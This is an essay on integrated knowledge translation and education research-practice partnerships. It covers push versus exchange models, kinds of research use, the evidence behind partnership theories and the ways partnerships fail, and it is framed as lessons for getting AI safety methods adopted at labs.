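# Integrated knowledge translation and research-practice partnerships, and what they show about getting AI safety methods into use

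## The one-way model of research use and its critics

In integrated knowledge translation (IKT), researchers work as partners with people who have the authority to act on the findings, starting with the choice of research question. The term comes from Canadian health research, where funders call these partners "knowledge users". They are clinicians, hospital managers, officials and sometimes patients. A similar approach in American education is the research-practice partnership (RPP), a long-term collaboration between researchers and a practice organisation, usually a school district, on problems the organisation faces. Writers in several fields use "co-production" as a general term for such research.

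IKT and RPPs grew out of a common complaint that much research never changes what anyone does. Graham, Kothari and colleagues (2018), in *Moving knowledge into action for more effective practice, programmes and policy*, list the failure to act on findings as one cause of an estimated $200 billion in wasted research funding. AI safety has the same problem. A method for testing or controlling an AI model protects nobody until engineers at a lab (a company that develops frontier models) use it routinely, and many of the people who devise such methods work elsewhere.

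### Push, pull and exchange

In the older, one-way model of how research reaches practice, called push translation, researchers choose a question, carry out a study and publish it. They or their funders then send out the findings as a guideline, a summary or a talk, and expect the intended users to adopt them. Nobody outside research takes part until the findings exist.

Medicine has built large institutions on the one-way model. *Is it time to drop the ‘knowledge translation’ metaphor?* (Greenhalgh and Wieringa, 2011) describes a pipeline with two parts, the first turning laboratory discoveries into treatments and the second bringing tested treatments into everyday care and policy. In 2006 the US National Institutes of Health began a programme that aimed to have 60 centres for translational science by 2012, at $500 million a year. Of 27 medical journals with "translational" in their titles,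 18 had started since 2008.

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who spent years studying how government uses social research, had doubted the sequence long before. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she argued that knowledge does not get used simply because it exists. In her account, social science seldom produces findings authoritative enough to compel action, or technologies that others can simply copy, and policymakers rarely listen until they already agree that a problem needs solving. Her point about technologies applies less where research does yield a tool, such as a drug or a piece of software.

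*Assessing country-level efforts to link research to action* (2006), by Lavis, Lomas and colleagues, compares push with its alternatives. It says push suits people who do not know that a finding concerns them, or who would rather ignore it. In "user pull", a clinician or civil servant with a decision to make looks to the research for an answer, and researchers can help by keeping good reviews where such people will find them. In "exchange", researchers and users work as partners and decide together what to ask, how to answer it, and how much weight to give the research against everything else the two sides know. A large enough organisation can combine all of these, as the planners of REACH-Policy, an East African health initiative, proposed to do. *Translating research into action* (2018), a study of research funders, equates exchange with IKT and contrasts its grant terms with those of push.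 A push grant might pay for a plain-language brief after the study ends, while an exchange grant requires a researcher and a knowledge user to apply together.

Lavis and colleagues do not rank exchange above the other approaches. A doctor with a patient in the room or an official who must brief the minister in five minutes cannot wait for a partnership to form. If only five researchers in a country study an issue, they cannot partner with every clinic there. Lavis and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme rests only indirectly on research; people were promoting workshops and one-stop websites that nobody had yet evaluated. The scheme leaves out commercial uses of research on the ground that the profit motive makes the setting different, so anyone who wants to use it for AI labs has to work out how it applies to commercial use.

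Funders have not settled on one approach. *How research funding agencies support science integration into policy and practice* (2014) found that 69% of the agencies it examined paid for push programmes, 62% for pull, and 62% for linkage and exchange. Only 23% paid for all three.

### How partnership became a policy

The idea that researchers and decision-makers form separate groups that need to be connected owes much to Nathan Caplan, who wrote of "two communities" in 1979. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes them as divided by language, values, rewards and professional ties. Researchers want a reliable account of the world and tend to add complications, but policymakers want a workable response to a particular problem quickly. Both sides contribute to the neglect of research. Researchers pick questions of no policy interest, report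 late and write for one another, while policymakers fail to say what they want to know and have little incentive to look for research. The Council found the metaphor helpful but limited, because it yields a long list of obstacles and no way to tell which matter most.

Jonathan Lomas, who headed the Canadian Health Services Research Foundation, proposed a practical response to the same divide. The foundation's purpose was to bring evidence into decisions about Canadian health care. In a 1997 paper quoted by Dobrow and colleagues (2010), he complained that researchers and decision-makers worked "largely independently", with mistaken ideas about each other's environment. He called for new organisations and new kinds of staff to keep them in touch, a remedy he named "linkage and exchange". Lomas's *The in-between world of knowledge brokering* (2007) gives the reasoning. One process produces facts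 and another brings in values. Lomas argues that facts can help people reach a consensus when the two processes are connected, but become secondary when they run separately.

The foundation wrote this into its grant rules by requiring health-system decision-makers to be co-principal applicants (Nguyen, Graham and colleagues, 2020, *How does integrated knowledge translation (IKT) compare to other collaborative research approaches*). The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the federal funder, then took up the idea. By the mid-2000s it had four standing grant programmes that required knowledge users as co-investigators. Their review panels had roughly equal numbers of researchers and knowledge users, and both groups judged every proposal for scientific merit and likely impact. Ian Graham, then the agency's vice-president for knowledge translation, named the approach IKT in 2007.

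Integrated knowledge translation (IKT) is one of many similar approaches, including participatory research and "engaged scholarship". Nguyen and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on these approaches, 14 of whom also co-wrote the paper, and most thought the similarities outweighed the differences. One difference that matters here is the choice of partner. Participatory research, which draws on Kurt Lewin's social psychology and Paulo Freire's teaching, aims to promote social justice and give power to the communities being studied. IKT researchers look for partners who can put the results into effect, and their stated purpose is to get more research used.

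Education in the United States changed in the same way. A consortium at the University of Chicago began studying the city's public schools in 1990 and became a model for later partnerships. In 2013 Cynthia Coburn, William Penuel and Kimberly Geil wrote what became the standard description of RPPs, a white paper for the William T. Grant Foundation, which funds research on young people. That year the research arm of the US Department of Education opened a grant programme for joint applications from researchers and education agencies. A national network of RPPs formed in 2016.

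### What counts as use

Any judgment of these partnerships depends on what counts as using research, and the field still uses distinctions that go back to Weiss. Use is instrumental when someone applies a finding directly to a decision, as when a hospital changes a drug protocol because of a trial. It is conceptual when research changes how people understand a problem without settling a particular decision. It is symbolic when people cite research to support a position they already hold, or commission a study to look diligent or delay a decision.

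Authors use these labels differently. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) treats tactical, political and symbolic use as one category. The National Research Council credits Weiss with the categories of tactical use and "imposed" use, in which a rule obliges an agency to apply evidence. It credits other scholars with the category of symbolic use, which it reserves for collecting information with no intention of taking it seriously.

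Weiss thought instrumental use was rare because it required many conditions to hold at once. There has to be a well-defined decision, and people with the authority to make it. The issue must depend at least partly on information, and somebody must have identified which information is needed. The research has to match the circumstances, give a clear answer, arrive while the decision-makers are still considering the issue, and offend no strong political interest. She called the expectation that all this would coincide "wildly optimistic". IKT and research partnerships can be seen as attempts to meet these conditions in advance, by starting from a decision and the person who will make it. Without such an arrangement, direct use does seem to be uncommon. The National Research Council cites an estimate that evidence-based programmes made up less than 0.2% of US nonmilitary discretionary spending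 in fiscal 2011.

Weiss believed that research influences officials mostly through concepts and generalisations, which filter into their thinking over years and from many studies. She had some reservations about this process, since half-truths filter in just as easily, and she suggested that the result might be "endarkenment".

The different kinds of research use need to be measured separately. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004) surveyed 833 government officials and found that instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use all played a significant part in their agencies, but that different factors explained each. A partnership could therefore increase one kind without changing the others. Transfer, meaning that a method from research becomes part of routine practice, is instrumental use, so a survey in which managers report that working with researchers broadened their thinking is not evidence of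 transfer. A partnership can also be a symbolic use in itself, since Weiss noticed that agencies sometimes ally themselves with well-known researchers for the prestige. Asking people whether they use research does not always reveal it, because they do not always know. The William T. Grant Foundation gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without being aware of the evidence behind it.

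### Where the pipeline breaks

Critics of push have found fault with nearly every step of the sequence, starting with the choice of research question. In a 2013 article on rehabilitation medicine, quoted at length in Research Impact Canada's *From Knowledge Translation to Engaged Scholarship*, Sarah Bowen and Ian Graham argued that research often goes unused because researchers have not addressed the problems that matter most to clinicians and managers. They saw this as a failure of production that better delivery cannot repair, although people commonly define the gap between knowledge and action as a problem of transfer. Graham and colleagues restated the diagnosis a little more cautiously in 2018, as something that "some now suggest". The National Research Council gives the example of a school district deciding whether to open charter schools. The district has limited interest in how such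 schools compare with others nationally. It wants to know how one would do in that district, with its own pupils and administration.

The diagnosis is plausible, but it is too easy to apply after the fact, because one can say that any neglected study answered the wrong question. Testing it would require comparing research that users helped to frame with research that they did not. Another difficulty is that practitioners do not always know which question they should ask, and the research that Weiss credited with changing how officials think did not need to share those officials' goals.

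Timing is also a problem, because researchers often cannot deliver while a policy is open to change. Lavis and colleagues report that timely research appears more likely to be used. Partnership should help, since a partner knows when the decision is due and can see results before publication. But the experts Nguyen and colleagues interviewed agreed that every form of collaborative research takes a great deal of time and money. If partners need two years to build trust, they will miss most decisions that come up during those years.

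Research that answers the right question on time must still fit the setting where people will use it. Greenhalgh and Wieringa trace this problem to the word "translation". They argue that the word assumes that knowledge consists of impersonal findings, that a clear gap separates knowing from doing, and that practice is more or less a series of rational decisions to which evidence can be applied. They describe a prompt on a general practitioner's screen that recommends chlamydia screening for a patient aged between 15 and 25. A doctor who doesn't follow it may know the evidence well and judge that the social situation calls for something else. For a 75-year-old with high cholesterol, one guideline recommends a statin and another advises against giving older people many drugs at once, so the doctor has to decide which matters more for this patient.

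John Gabbay and Andrée le May watched general practitioners at work and never saw one consult a guideline while seeing a patient. The doctors relied on what Gabbay and le May call "mindlines", internal guidelines they had built up from training, reading and experience and kept adjusting in conversation with colleagues. *10 years of mindlines* (Wieringa and Greenhalgh, 2015) reviews how other researchers had since developed the idea. If the idea is right, written guidelines reach practice mostly through conversations among people who trust one another, and outside researchers are not part of those conversations.

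Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the same difficulty in economic terms in 1994. He defined the "stickiness" of information as the extra cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person there can use. Information may be sticky because it is tacit, because solving the problem takes so much of it, or because the recipient lacks the background to absorb it. Von Hippel argued that when the information needed to solve a problem is sticky, problem-solving tends to move to the site that holds it. When two sites each hold some, the work goes back and forth between them, or the parties divide the problem into pieces they can work on separately. This is perhaps the clearest argument for partnership, because it also helps identify when a partnership is unnecessary. If a researcher's knowledge of methods and a practitioner's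 knowledge of the setting are both sticky, it makes sense for them to work together. If the practitioner can write down the relevant facts on a page, push is enough, and randomised experiments have found cases in which push alone changed what officials did.

Local knowledge can still be wrong. For 25 years, doctors gave heart-attack patients lidocaine as a preventive with no evidence that it worked. The practice was thoroughly embedded in mindlines, and correcting it required a finding from outside.

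The last complaint is that people who had no hand in a study have no stake in what becomes of it. *Community-based knowledge transfer and exchange* (2010) suggests that users may value research more if they help to originate, design and conduct it. Weiss had observed something similar in politics, where findings do better if partisans are ready to fight for them. But people with a stake in the research can also come to favour a particular answer. Greenhalgh, in a commentary on how organisations exchange knowledge, accepts that the pipeline model fits situations in which people broadly agree about the problem. Where they are sharply divided, the parties count as knowledge whatever they find convincing and can use in the argument, and a research partner is likely to be one of those parties.

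### The seventeen-year figure

Critics of the pipeline often say that research takes 17 years, on average, to reach practice. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) looked for the basis of this figure. They found 23 papers that quantified delays in health research, but hardly any two had measured the same thing.

Three sources give a figure of 17 years, but for different intervals. Balas and Boren (2000) added up other studies' estimates of the delay at successive stages. One of those estimates was a range of 6 to 13 years, and using the full range makes their total 17 to 23 years. Grant and colleagues (2003) took five advances in the care of newborns and traced citations back through four generations of papers. This span was 13 years for artificial surfactant, 21 for intravenous feeding and 17 for the other three. It measures how long research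 took to build on earlier research, and does not extend to use in patient care. A 2009 book by Wratschko gives 17 years as the upper limit for the time between discovering a drug and selling it. Hanney and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, likewise conclude that the three estimates cover different, if overlapping, parts of the process.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the averages are similar because citation indexes, records and people's memories only go back so far, and longer delays therefore go unmeasured. Only one of the studies they reviewed used implementation in practice as its endpoint, and most ignored the time between a guideline's publication and its use.

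The figure has a worse defect for the argument about partnership. Several of the studies start from an established treatment and trace it back to the research behind it, so they cannot include research that nobody used. They measure how long successful research took to reach use, but not how much research never gets used, which was the original complaint. They also do not compare research done with users to research done without them.

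Some of the delay is also useful, since trials and safety checks take time. But speed is still valuable. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that the health gains from British cardiovascular research returned 9% a year assuming a 17-year lag, 13% assuming 10 years and 6% assuming 25. How far the lag can shrink depends on the circumstances. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) considered how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years, and regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's genome becoming public.

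### Two claims about partnership

The case for IKT and RPPs rests on the claim that partnership makes research more likely to be used. Advocates argue that if users help choose the question, the research will fit their problem and setting, and they will want to act on it. Funders adopted this claim well before there was strong evidence for it. Graham and colleagues, who are among IKT's leading advocates, wrote in 2018 that the research supporting it was limited and not yet conclusive, and they cited a survey that had found no association between engaging users and the usefulness of the research. Kreindler (2019), in *When Coproduction Is Unproductive*, discusses Canadian health leaders who had taken an active part in partnerships and still described research as irrelevant and unhelpful.

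Critics of partnership argue that it reduces researchers' independence, meaning their freedom to choose the question, reach any conclusion and publish it without the consent of the organisation under study. Kreindler argues that some of the barriers between researchers and decision-makers are legitimate and beneficial, and that nobody should try to remove them all. Greenhalgh and Wieringa, who also criticise push, see a "sinister potential" in partnerships between researchers, government and industry, because the partners can build hidden biases into the design of a research programme. The same influence that lets a partner steer a study toward what the organisation needs to know also lets it steer the study away from what the organisation would rather not find out. Greenhalgh and Wieringa suggest using independent facilitators to expose such biases as part of a partnership's governance,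 though they add that there was very little research at the time on how to do this well.

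## How joint question-setting is meant to produce research that gets used

Advocates of IKT expect people to use research they have helped to shape. Kothari, McCutcheon and Graham (2017), in *Defining Integrated Knowledge Translation and Moving Forward*, wrote the definition that later papers on IKT often quote. In their model, the knowledge users name the problem and have "the authority to implement the research recommendations". The researchers bring skill in research methods, while the knowledge users know the setting and have a better idea of what could change there.

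### Who counts as a knowledge user

The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the funder that named IKT, uses "knowledge user" more loosely. CIHR's *Knowledge User Engagement* lists practitioners, policymakers and health administrators, but also educators, community leaders and people in charities, patient groups, companies and the media. Many of these people could use a finding in their own work but could not change how a hospital or health authority operates.

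Authority matters because findings change practice only when somebody acts on them. If a study finds that a hospital sends patients home too early, someone still has to rewrite the discharge procedure and find money for the extra beds. If that person helped choose the question and agreed to the method, the researchers do not have to find them afterwards and persuade them that the study applies to their hospital. In *Guide to Researcher and Knowledge-User Collaboration in Health Research*, Parry, Salsberg and Macaulay describe an imaginary team with a rigorous study and solid results that cannot work out why nobody will use them. They ask whether the team could have looked for likely users before it began.

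The same requirement excludes some people. In *How does integrated knowledge translation work?*, Kothari, Sibbald and colleagues (2025) set out to review partnerships with policymakers, administrators and practitioners. They excluded people whose expertise comes from living with an illness, reasoning that they tend not to make decisions about the health system. Patients were still among the partners in 14 of the 84 papers they kept. Other researchers also apply the IKT label to panels that include patients and relatives. A theory about partners with the authority to order changes may therefore not hold for all the partnerships in the literature, since some partners can only request them.

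### What partners do at each stage

Partners can help choose the question, design the study, collect data, interpret the results and apply them. Earlier reviews summarised by Kothari and colleagues found that collaboration works better when it starts with setting the research agenda and the question.

*Surveying the local public health response to COVID-19 in Canada* (2021) gives a simple example of the first two stages. The knowledge users, mainly medical officers of health in local public health units, told the researchers what they most wanted to learn, and the researchers based the priority questions on their answers. The officers then commented on the draft survey, including its length, clarity and the value of the information it would produce. Three of them tried it out, and the researchers revised it again.

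Partners are useful during data collection because they often know things that would take researchers months to discover, such as who controls access to a site and what would persuade people there to take part. *Facilitators and Barriers to Participating in an Integrated Knowledge Translation Panel* (Jawanda, Toulany and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian project to choose quality indicators for the move from children's to adult health services. The project's 15-member panel of young patients, caregivers, healthcare providers and health-system leaders refined the list of candidate indicators before the main study began, helped to plan recruitment and advised on plain-language materials. Some panel members also moderated an online discussion among the study's participants.

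At the interpretation stage, partners help decide what the results mean for practice and which recommendations are feasible. The Canadian panel and the researchers reviewed the preliminary findings at a consensus meeting, which settled the final list of indicators. The recommendations should then be easier to apply, because the people who must carry them out already know the reasons for them. *Community-based participatory research and integrated knowledge translation* (Jull, Giles and Graham, 2017) cites a child mental health treatment programme, delivered at a distance, that researchers and knowledge users developed and evaluated together before it moved into clinical practice.

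Few partners do all of this. According to Kothari and colleagues, some give only strategic advice while others work on the details of the method, depending on their expertise and available time. This flexibility is sensible because a hospital manager, for example, has little reason to code interviews. But because roles vary, readers can tell little from the label "IKT" about who made which decisions.

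### How it differs from participatory research

Partners in community-based participatory research may also help with everything from the question to the final report, so its meetings might look much like those in IKT. Jull and colleagues find that the differences lie in why people do the research and where each approach came from.

Participatory research grew out of citizen-led movements, feminist scholarship and the work of Lewin and Freire. It starts from a topic that matters to a community, often a marginalised one, and aims at social change. Researchers try to increase the community's capacity and its control over the research, and they count that empowerment as a result in itself. One example from Jull and colleagues is a faith-based programme to raise cancer awareness among African Americans.

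IKT came from research funders and is motivated by the need for applicable knowledge, although an IKT study may also serve social justice. Capacity-building in IKT focuses on how well researchers and knowledge users work together to produce and apply knowledge. Jull and colleagues say that changing power relations is not a primary aim of IKT, although partners may have to deal with them.

The two approaches therefore have different standards of success. If residents of a poor neighbourhood learn to run their own studies and gain a say in local services, a participatory project has achieved much of its purpose, even if no health authority adopts its findings. An IKT project with the same result would have missed its main goal. Jull and colleagues advise researchers to decide whether they want social change or the application of findings before choosing an approach.

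Crosschild, Huynh and colleagues (2021), in *Where is critical analysis of power and positionality in knowledge translation?*, see IKT as partly a reaction against research that ignored power relations, but criticize its literature for still leaving them largely unaddressed. Kothari and colleagues have since made that criticism more important in practice, because in their theory the use of research depends on partners sharing power.

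### The 2025 theory of how IKT works

Kothari and colleagues carried out a realist review, a method for working out what makes an intervention work, for whom and in what conditions. Many systematic reviews are instead designed to find out whether an intervention works and how large its average effect is. Realist reviewers start with a rough theory, look for studies that bear on it, and revise the theory as they read.

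The theory links context, mechanism and outcome. Context is the conditions in which people try the intervention, and the mechanism is the response to it that produces the outcome. Kreindler (2018), in *Advancing the evaluation of integrated knowledge translation*, illustrates this with an intervention that consists of a pamphlet about colon cancer. The pamphlet works *because* patients learn something and come to think better of screening (mechanisms), *unless* they cannot read it well, cannot bear to think about cancer or have no clinic they can go to (context). Similarly, holding monthly meetings is an activity, and the trust that members develop at them is a mechanism.

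Kothari and colleagues worked in two phases. Team members, who were experts in IKT, nominated papers that described the process in detail. The team turned 16 of these into "if this, then that" statements, added more from a wider set of 100 articles, and discussed them in light of their own experience. They settled on two outcomes that IKT should produce: findings relevant to knowledge users, and the use of those findings in decisions. They then searched six databases for health care studies and tested their draft theories against 84 papers.

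The revised theory begins with infrastructure, which covers money, staff time, leadership and decisions about who gets the resources. Kothari and colleagues argue that suitable infrastructure leads to an effective partnership, which in turn produces relevant findings. In one reviewed stroke project, a consultant could submit questions for researchers to prioritise. Funding covered some of the lead clinician's time and let the stroke team visit other centres to promote the method. Other health organisations had declined to partner with researchers because they could not spare the resources.

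Kothari and colleagues make the same argument for role clarity, meaning that everyone knows what they are supposed to do, how much time it will take and what the project is for. In one study, members of a rural advisory board wanted a clearer and more consistent account of their responsibilities. In another, people understood their roles at the start but lost track of them as the work went on. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing roles regularly, because people's interests and free time change. They could not determine whether a partnership needs both infrastructure and role clarity or only one.

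In their account, the members of an effective partnership trust and respect each other, meet regularly and bring different kinds of experience. Knowledge users contribute ideas instead of just answering the researchers' requests. As a result, the study addresses a question that matters to them, and they get the answer in time and in a form they can use.

Kothari and colleagues add power sharing to explain how relevant findings come to be used. Most of the papers they read followed the sociologist Max Weber in treating power as the ability to carry out one's will despite resistance. Partners share it when each can influence the agenda. Teams in the reviewed studies tried several ways to achieve this. In one model, community organisations received funds directly. Another team would not move on in a meeting until everybody agreed, and had a coordinator from outside the study check in privately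 with partners.

Power sharing is supposed to produce "synergy", in which partners come to feel that the benefits of working together outweigh the drawbacks, and they pursue shared goals as a single group. Kothari and colleagues argue that synergy leads to findings being used, because partners with a shared purpose can spread them through their own networks and keep working together after the grant ends. In one case, the partners signed a second agreement that extended their project by three years.

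According to this theory, effective partnership is necessary for research to be used, but not sufficient. Members of a team may trust each other, attend every meeting and agree that their findings are relevant, and still nobody may act on the findings. If that is right, a funder cannot judge whether a partnership has worked by asking how well it ran or whether its results were relevant, because both questions concern steps that come before use.

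### How far the evidence supports the theory

The theory is plausible and improves on the long lists of barriers and facilitators in earlier reviews. But Kothari and colleagues built it from evidence that cannot show how often the process works.

The main problem is the choice of cases. Kothari and colleagues accepted only papers that evaluated the IKT approach, a rule they added after registering their plan. Some of those papers had deliberately picked successful partnerships or people with experience of IKT, and Kothari and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not apply to struggling partnerships. Testing whether power sharing leads to use would also require teams that shared power but had their findings ignored, and teams whose findings were used even though the researchers made all the decisions. Without those cases, we can't rule out that power sharing is common among successful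 partnerships simply because it is common among partnerships that people write about.

The papers were also mostly qualitative (66 of the 84, or 79%). Interviews and case studies are well suited to finding mechanisms, because participants can describe why they trusted a partner or stopped coming to meetings. They are much weaker evidence of what caused an organisation to change a policy, and they give no estimate of how much more often partnered research gets used. The reviewers excluded low- and middle-income countries, and 72 of the papers came from Canada, the United States or Britain. They also excluded research done after the COVID-19 restrictions of early 2020, so the theory doesn't cover the later shift to remote work. The reviewers have begun interviewing IKT experts to find out whether the theory needs revising.

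Those experts may well share the reviewers' outlook. Graham, who named IKT, is one of the reviewers, and a CIHR grant funded the review through a research network devoted to IKT. The 84 papers include several by the reviewers Kothari, Sibbald and Graham. The reviewers tested draft theories that came partly from their own experience against a literature they had helped to write. This doesn't make the theory wrong, and people who have run partnerships know things about them that outsiders would miss. *A qualitative descriptive study to explore evaluation and effects* (2026), on partnered rehabilitation research in Canada, reports findings that agree with the review, but these too come from qualitative research on partnerships.

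Some of the theory is also true by definition. Kothari and colleagues describe synergy as a "levelling up" of effective partnership, so it cannot exist without one. They also say that effective partners are committed to equitable relations, which sounds much like power sharing, so an observer might find it hard to tell which stage a team had reached. People sometimes act on findings from studies they had no part in, so effective partnership can be necessary only for the route to research use that the theory describes.

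"Use" is also a broad term here. The team regarded implementation as desirable, but it also treated considering and discussing the findings as a good outcome and recognised symbolic use as a type of use. The papers reported moderate changes in practice, policy and health. For example, some health units adopted a set of indicators to assess their own work on health equity. Many of the outcomes would not meet the stricter test of transfer into routine practice.

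The review shows that people in apparently successful partnerships repeatedly describe these conditions and responses. It presents its conclusions as hypotheses for others to test in different settings. Only comparisons can show whether partnered research gets used more than other research.

### A co-produced Cochrane review

The latest update of a review of patient decision aids shows what a well-run project can achieve and how little its evaluation may reveal about whether the research gets used. Decision aids help patients choose between options based on the evidence and their own values. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, first published the review in 1999 and had since published several editions. Researchers led the earlier updates. For the sixth, the team obtained CIHR funding to use an IKT approach, and it studied its own work in *Evaluation of an integrated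 knowledge translation approach* (2024).

The team had 21 members in six countries: twelve researchers, five clinicians who also did research, three patients or members of the public, and a graduate student. They prepared the research protocol together before applying for the grant. From March 2022, an executive committee that included a patient met every two weeks. The rest of the team could attend and received a monthly email. The whole team met online for an hour before the work began, and for another hour in February 2023 to discuss what the preliminary results meant. The team submitted the review in April 2023.

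Before the work began, 20 members completed a survey that divided it into 12 steps. For each step, they could ask to take part or only to hear about progress. All 20 wanted to comment on the draft article and 18 wanted to help interpret the results, but only three wanted to search for reports outside academic journals. For six steps, no patient asked to take part.

In May 2023, 17 of the 20 members completed a second survey. All 17 said the project had been co-production to a large or very large extent, and 16 were very or totally satisfied with how far the team had involved them. The survey included a 22-item questionnaire that measures how meaningful people find their involvement in research, on a scale from 0 to 100. Thirteen members scored in the highest band, two in the next and two in the moderate band. Only researchers were dissatisfied with their part in any step, and some of them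 said other commitments had kept them from doing more. Members also said co-production took more time and coordination.

These results are good for the partnership, but the team was evaluating itself, and its members may have wanted to be kind. Everyone surveyed had worked with systematic reviews and decision aids before, and most had graduate degrees. The evaluation had a before-and-after design, but the first survey mainly recorded what people wanted to do and the second how they felt about what they had done, so the surveys cannot show that IKT changed anything.

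The project also lacked some of the features that are supposed to make IKT work. The team was updating an existing review and could change little of its design, so the partners had less to decide about the question. The team included patients and clinicians, but listed no hospital manager or health official with the authority to introduce decision aids across a service. The second survey went out a month after submission, too early for the published review to have changed any clinic's practice. One researcher predicted greater uptake of the findings, but the evaluation documented only what the 2025 theory would call an effective partnership and did not measure uptake.

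Kreindler cites a review of 13 IKT studies, only four of which checked whether the research had influenced policy or services. Two of those four were inconclusive. Researchers more often reported better relationships, new skills or more relevant research. Instead of asking decision-makers whether they "used" a study, Kreindler suggests asking whether their organisation took a particular action the research recommended and, if so, whether the research was a reason. Their answers may still be unreliable, but they are easier to check than a general impression that the research was helpful.

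### How partnerships fail

If use depends on sharing power, researchers need to know when they are sharing it. In *Addressing power imbalance in research*, Cameron, Kothari and Fiolet (2025) searched for health studies that discussed both IKT and power, and found eleven. None defined power, and discussion of it tended to appear in the background section, with little in the methods.

Researchers who said they wanted to share power often kept the main decisions for themselves. In a project to design a home exercise programme for people who had had a stroke, a small core team of researchers and knowledge users made the key choices. A wider group of knowledge users could only give advice, at workshops. The researchers said they made most of the decisions because they spent the most time on the project. This is an ordinary way to divide work, but Cameron and colleagues find it hard to reconcile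 with the team's principle of partnership. In a study of long-term care, the advisory group was unpaid. In at least one better example, the partners agreed on every decision, from the research question to how they would share the findings.

Eleven papers are not many, and Cameron and colleagues did not assess their quality. They also point out that journals' word limits discourage authors from describing how they share power, so a team may do it without reporting it. But these papers had at least raised the subject, and the rest of the literature is unlikely to define it better. For now, the last part of the 2025 theory is very hard to test, because nobody can compare teams that shared power with teams that did not if the published studies do not define what sharing it means.

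People can also hold back without anyone silencing them. Jawanda and colleagues interviewed 11 of the 15 members of the Canadian panel on children's health services. Most were enthusiastic, but some young people and caregivers had kept quiet when they disagreed with senior professionals. One young member would not tell a doctor or professor that they were wrong. A caregiver felt that any health professional at the table had more power than someone who depended on health services. This imbalance was between the knowledge users themselves, so researchers would not have removed it by treating everyone alike.

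The panel completed the same questionnaire as the Cochrane team, and ten members averaged 88 out of 100. The three lowest scores, 81, 75 and 68, came from the caregiver, the young member and a healthcare provider who felt "very peripheral" to the project. Their discomfort showed in their individual scores, but a reader who saw only the average would have missed it. A partnership can therefore look successful even when its least powerful members keep their objections to themselves and the researchers lose the criticism they recruited those members to provide. In *Working Together to Meet in the Middle* (2026), an interview study of mental health research, one participant described the partner with lived experience as "a bit of a lower rank person", more an invited guest than a leader, and had never seen such a partner given equal power.

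Most of this work concerns patients and families, who usually have less power than the researchers. A partner with the authority to implement findings, such as a ministry or a hospital board, may have more. It can control the money, the data and access to staff, and then it is the researchers who need a share of the power. Kreindler mentions the possibility that one side will co-opt the other and that evidence will be distorted or suppressed as a result.

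Staff turnover causes a simpler kind of failure. When a manager who helped choose the question leaves halfway through a study, the successor takes over the authority to act on the research, but not the trust built with the researchers or the reasons for caring about the question. Kothari and colleagues report that turnover among knowledge users is a recurring difficulty once a relationship has formed. They advise partners to keep revisiting roles, which may help a team adjust, but the new manager will still have had no part in the decisions already made.

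Kreindler's own theory of IKT traces how findings get from the research team into the organisation's decisions. Working together builds skills and relationships, which make the findings more credible and usable. Such findings change what decision-makers believe, and those beliefs then have to inform an actual decision. The process can break down at any of these points. The findings may be inconclusive or contradict what managers expect, the organisation may make its decision before the study ends, or political pressure may outweigh evidence that managers have considered carefully. Kreindler would not necessarily call that last case a failure of IKT.

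Kothari and colleagues deliberately left influences from outside the organisation out of their theory and concentrated on how partners work together. Kreindler gives more attention to how organisations make decisions. She cites research that found only about a third of strategic decisions involved a real search for options. In the rest, managers considered a single idea. If an organisation moves from one crisis to the next, even a skilful partnership with strong synergy may have no well-run decision to inform. Kreindler therefore questions whether researchers should always aim for the deepest possible involvement. She suggests that in badly run organisations they might achieve more through limited collaborations on narrow problems.

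## Research-practice partnerships in education

An IKT partnership often ends with the grant that paid for it. An RPP is supposed to continue from one study to the next, and researchers and school leaders commit to it before they know what the later studies will be about. In *Research-Practice Partnerships in Education*, Coburn, Penuel and Farrell (2015) reviewed the evidence on what RPPs achieve. They note that American educators also use the word "partnership" for looser arrangements, such as consulting contracts or agreements that let a university test its inventions in a school.

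### The definition and its revision

Coburn and her co-authors use the five-part definition from the 2013 white paper. The collaboration is long-term, and it deals with problems that school staff face, whether or not those problems interest other academics. Both sides benefit, and they negotiate the work and share authority over it. They deliberately structure the relationship with agreed roles, rules and routines. They also produce original analysis, using either new data or the district's own records.

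RPPs resemble action research, in which teachers investigate their own classrooms. In *Research-practice partnerships in education*, Penuel, Furtak and Farrell (2021) say RPPs differ because their researchers also want findings that apply elsewhere, and because they study how a whole school system takes up a change.

The William T. Grant Foundation's *Research-Practice Partnerships in Education*, a 2021 report on the state of the field, redefined these partnerships as lasting collaborations that use "engagement with research" to improve education or make it more equitable. The partners organise the collaboration to connect different kinds of expertise and to shift power so that everyone has a say. The new definition replaces original analysis with "engagement with research" and drops mutual benefit. Brookings' *The evolving world of education research-practice partnerships* explains that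 many partnerships had struggled to say whether their work benefited both sides, since a journal article mostly helps the researchers. The practice partner no longer has to be a school district, and can be a museum, a community group or a state agency.

The 2021 definition brings RPPs closer to participatory research but makes them harder to evaluate. Suppose a university kept control of a project and the district used the findings anyway. This would not count as evidence against the idea that sharing power matters, because the project would not qualify as an RPP. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a partnership produced original analysis, but not whether it shifted power.

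### Three ways of working

The 2013 white paper divided RPPs into three types. One is the research alliance, in which researchers study a district's policies, report to decision-makers and help them work out what to do next. *Case Study II* (Coburn, Penuel and Geil, 2013) describes a New York alliance that has worked with the city's Department of Education since 2008 and aims to provide "non-partisan evidence".

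In a design research partnership, researchers and educators build something together, such as a curriculum unit or a way of training teachers. They try it in classrooms, revise it and try it again. Penuel, Furtak and Farrell describe a partnership in Colorado that began with a small group from one university and one school district working on a single line of research. The partnership grew into several projects on science teaching across the district.

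A networked improvement community links many schools, districts or colleges that share a problem. The members agree on a measurable aim, and each tries a small change, measures what happens and tells the others. When a change works in one place, members test it in a different setting to learn both whether and where it works. The Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching has done the most to promote this method.

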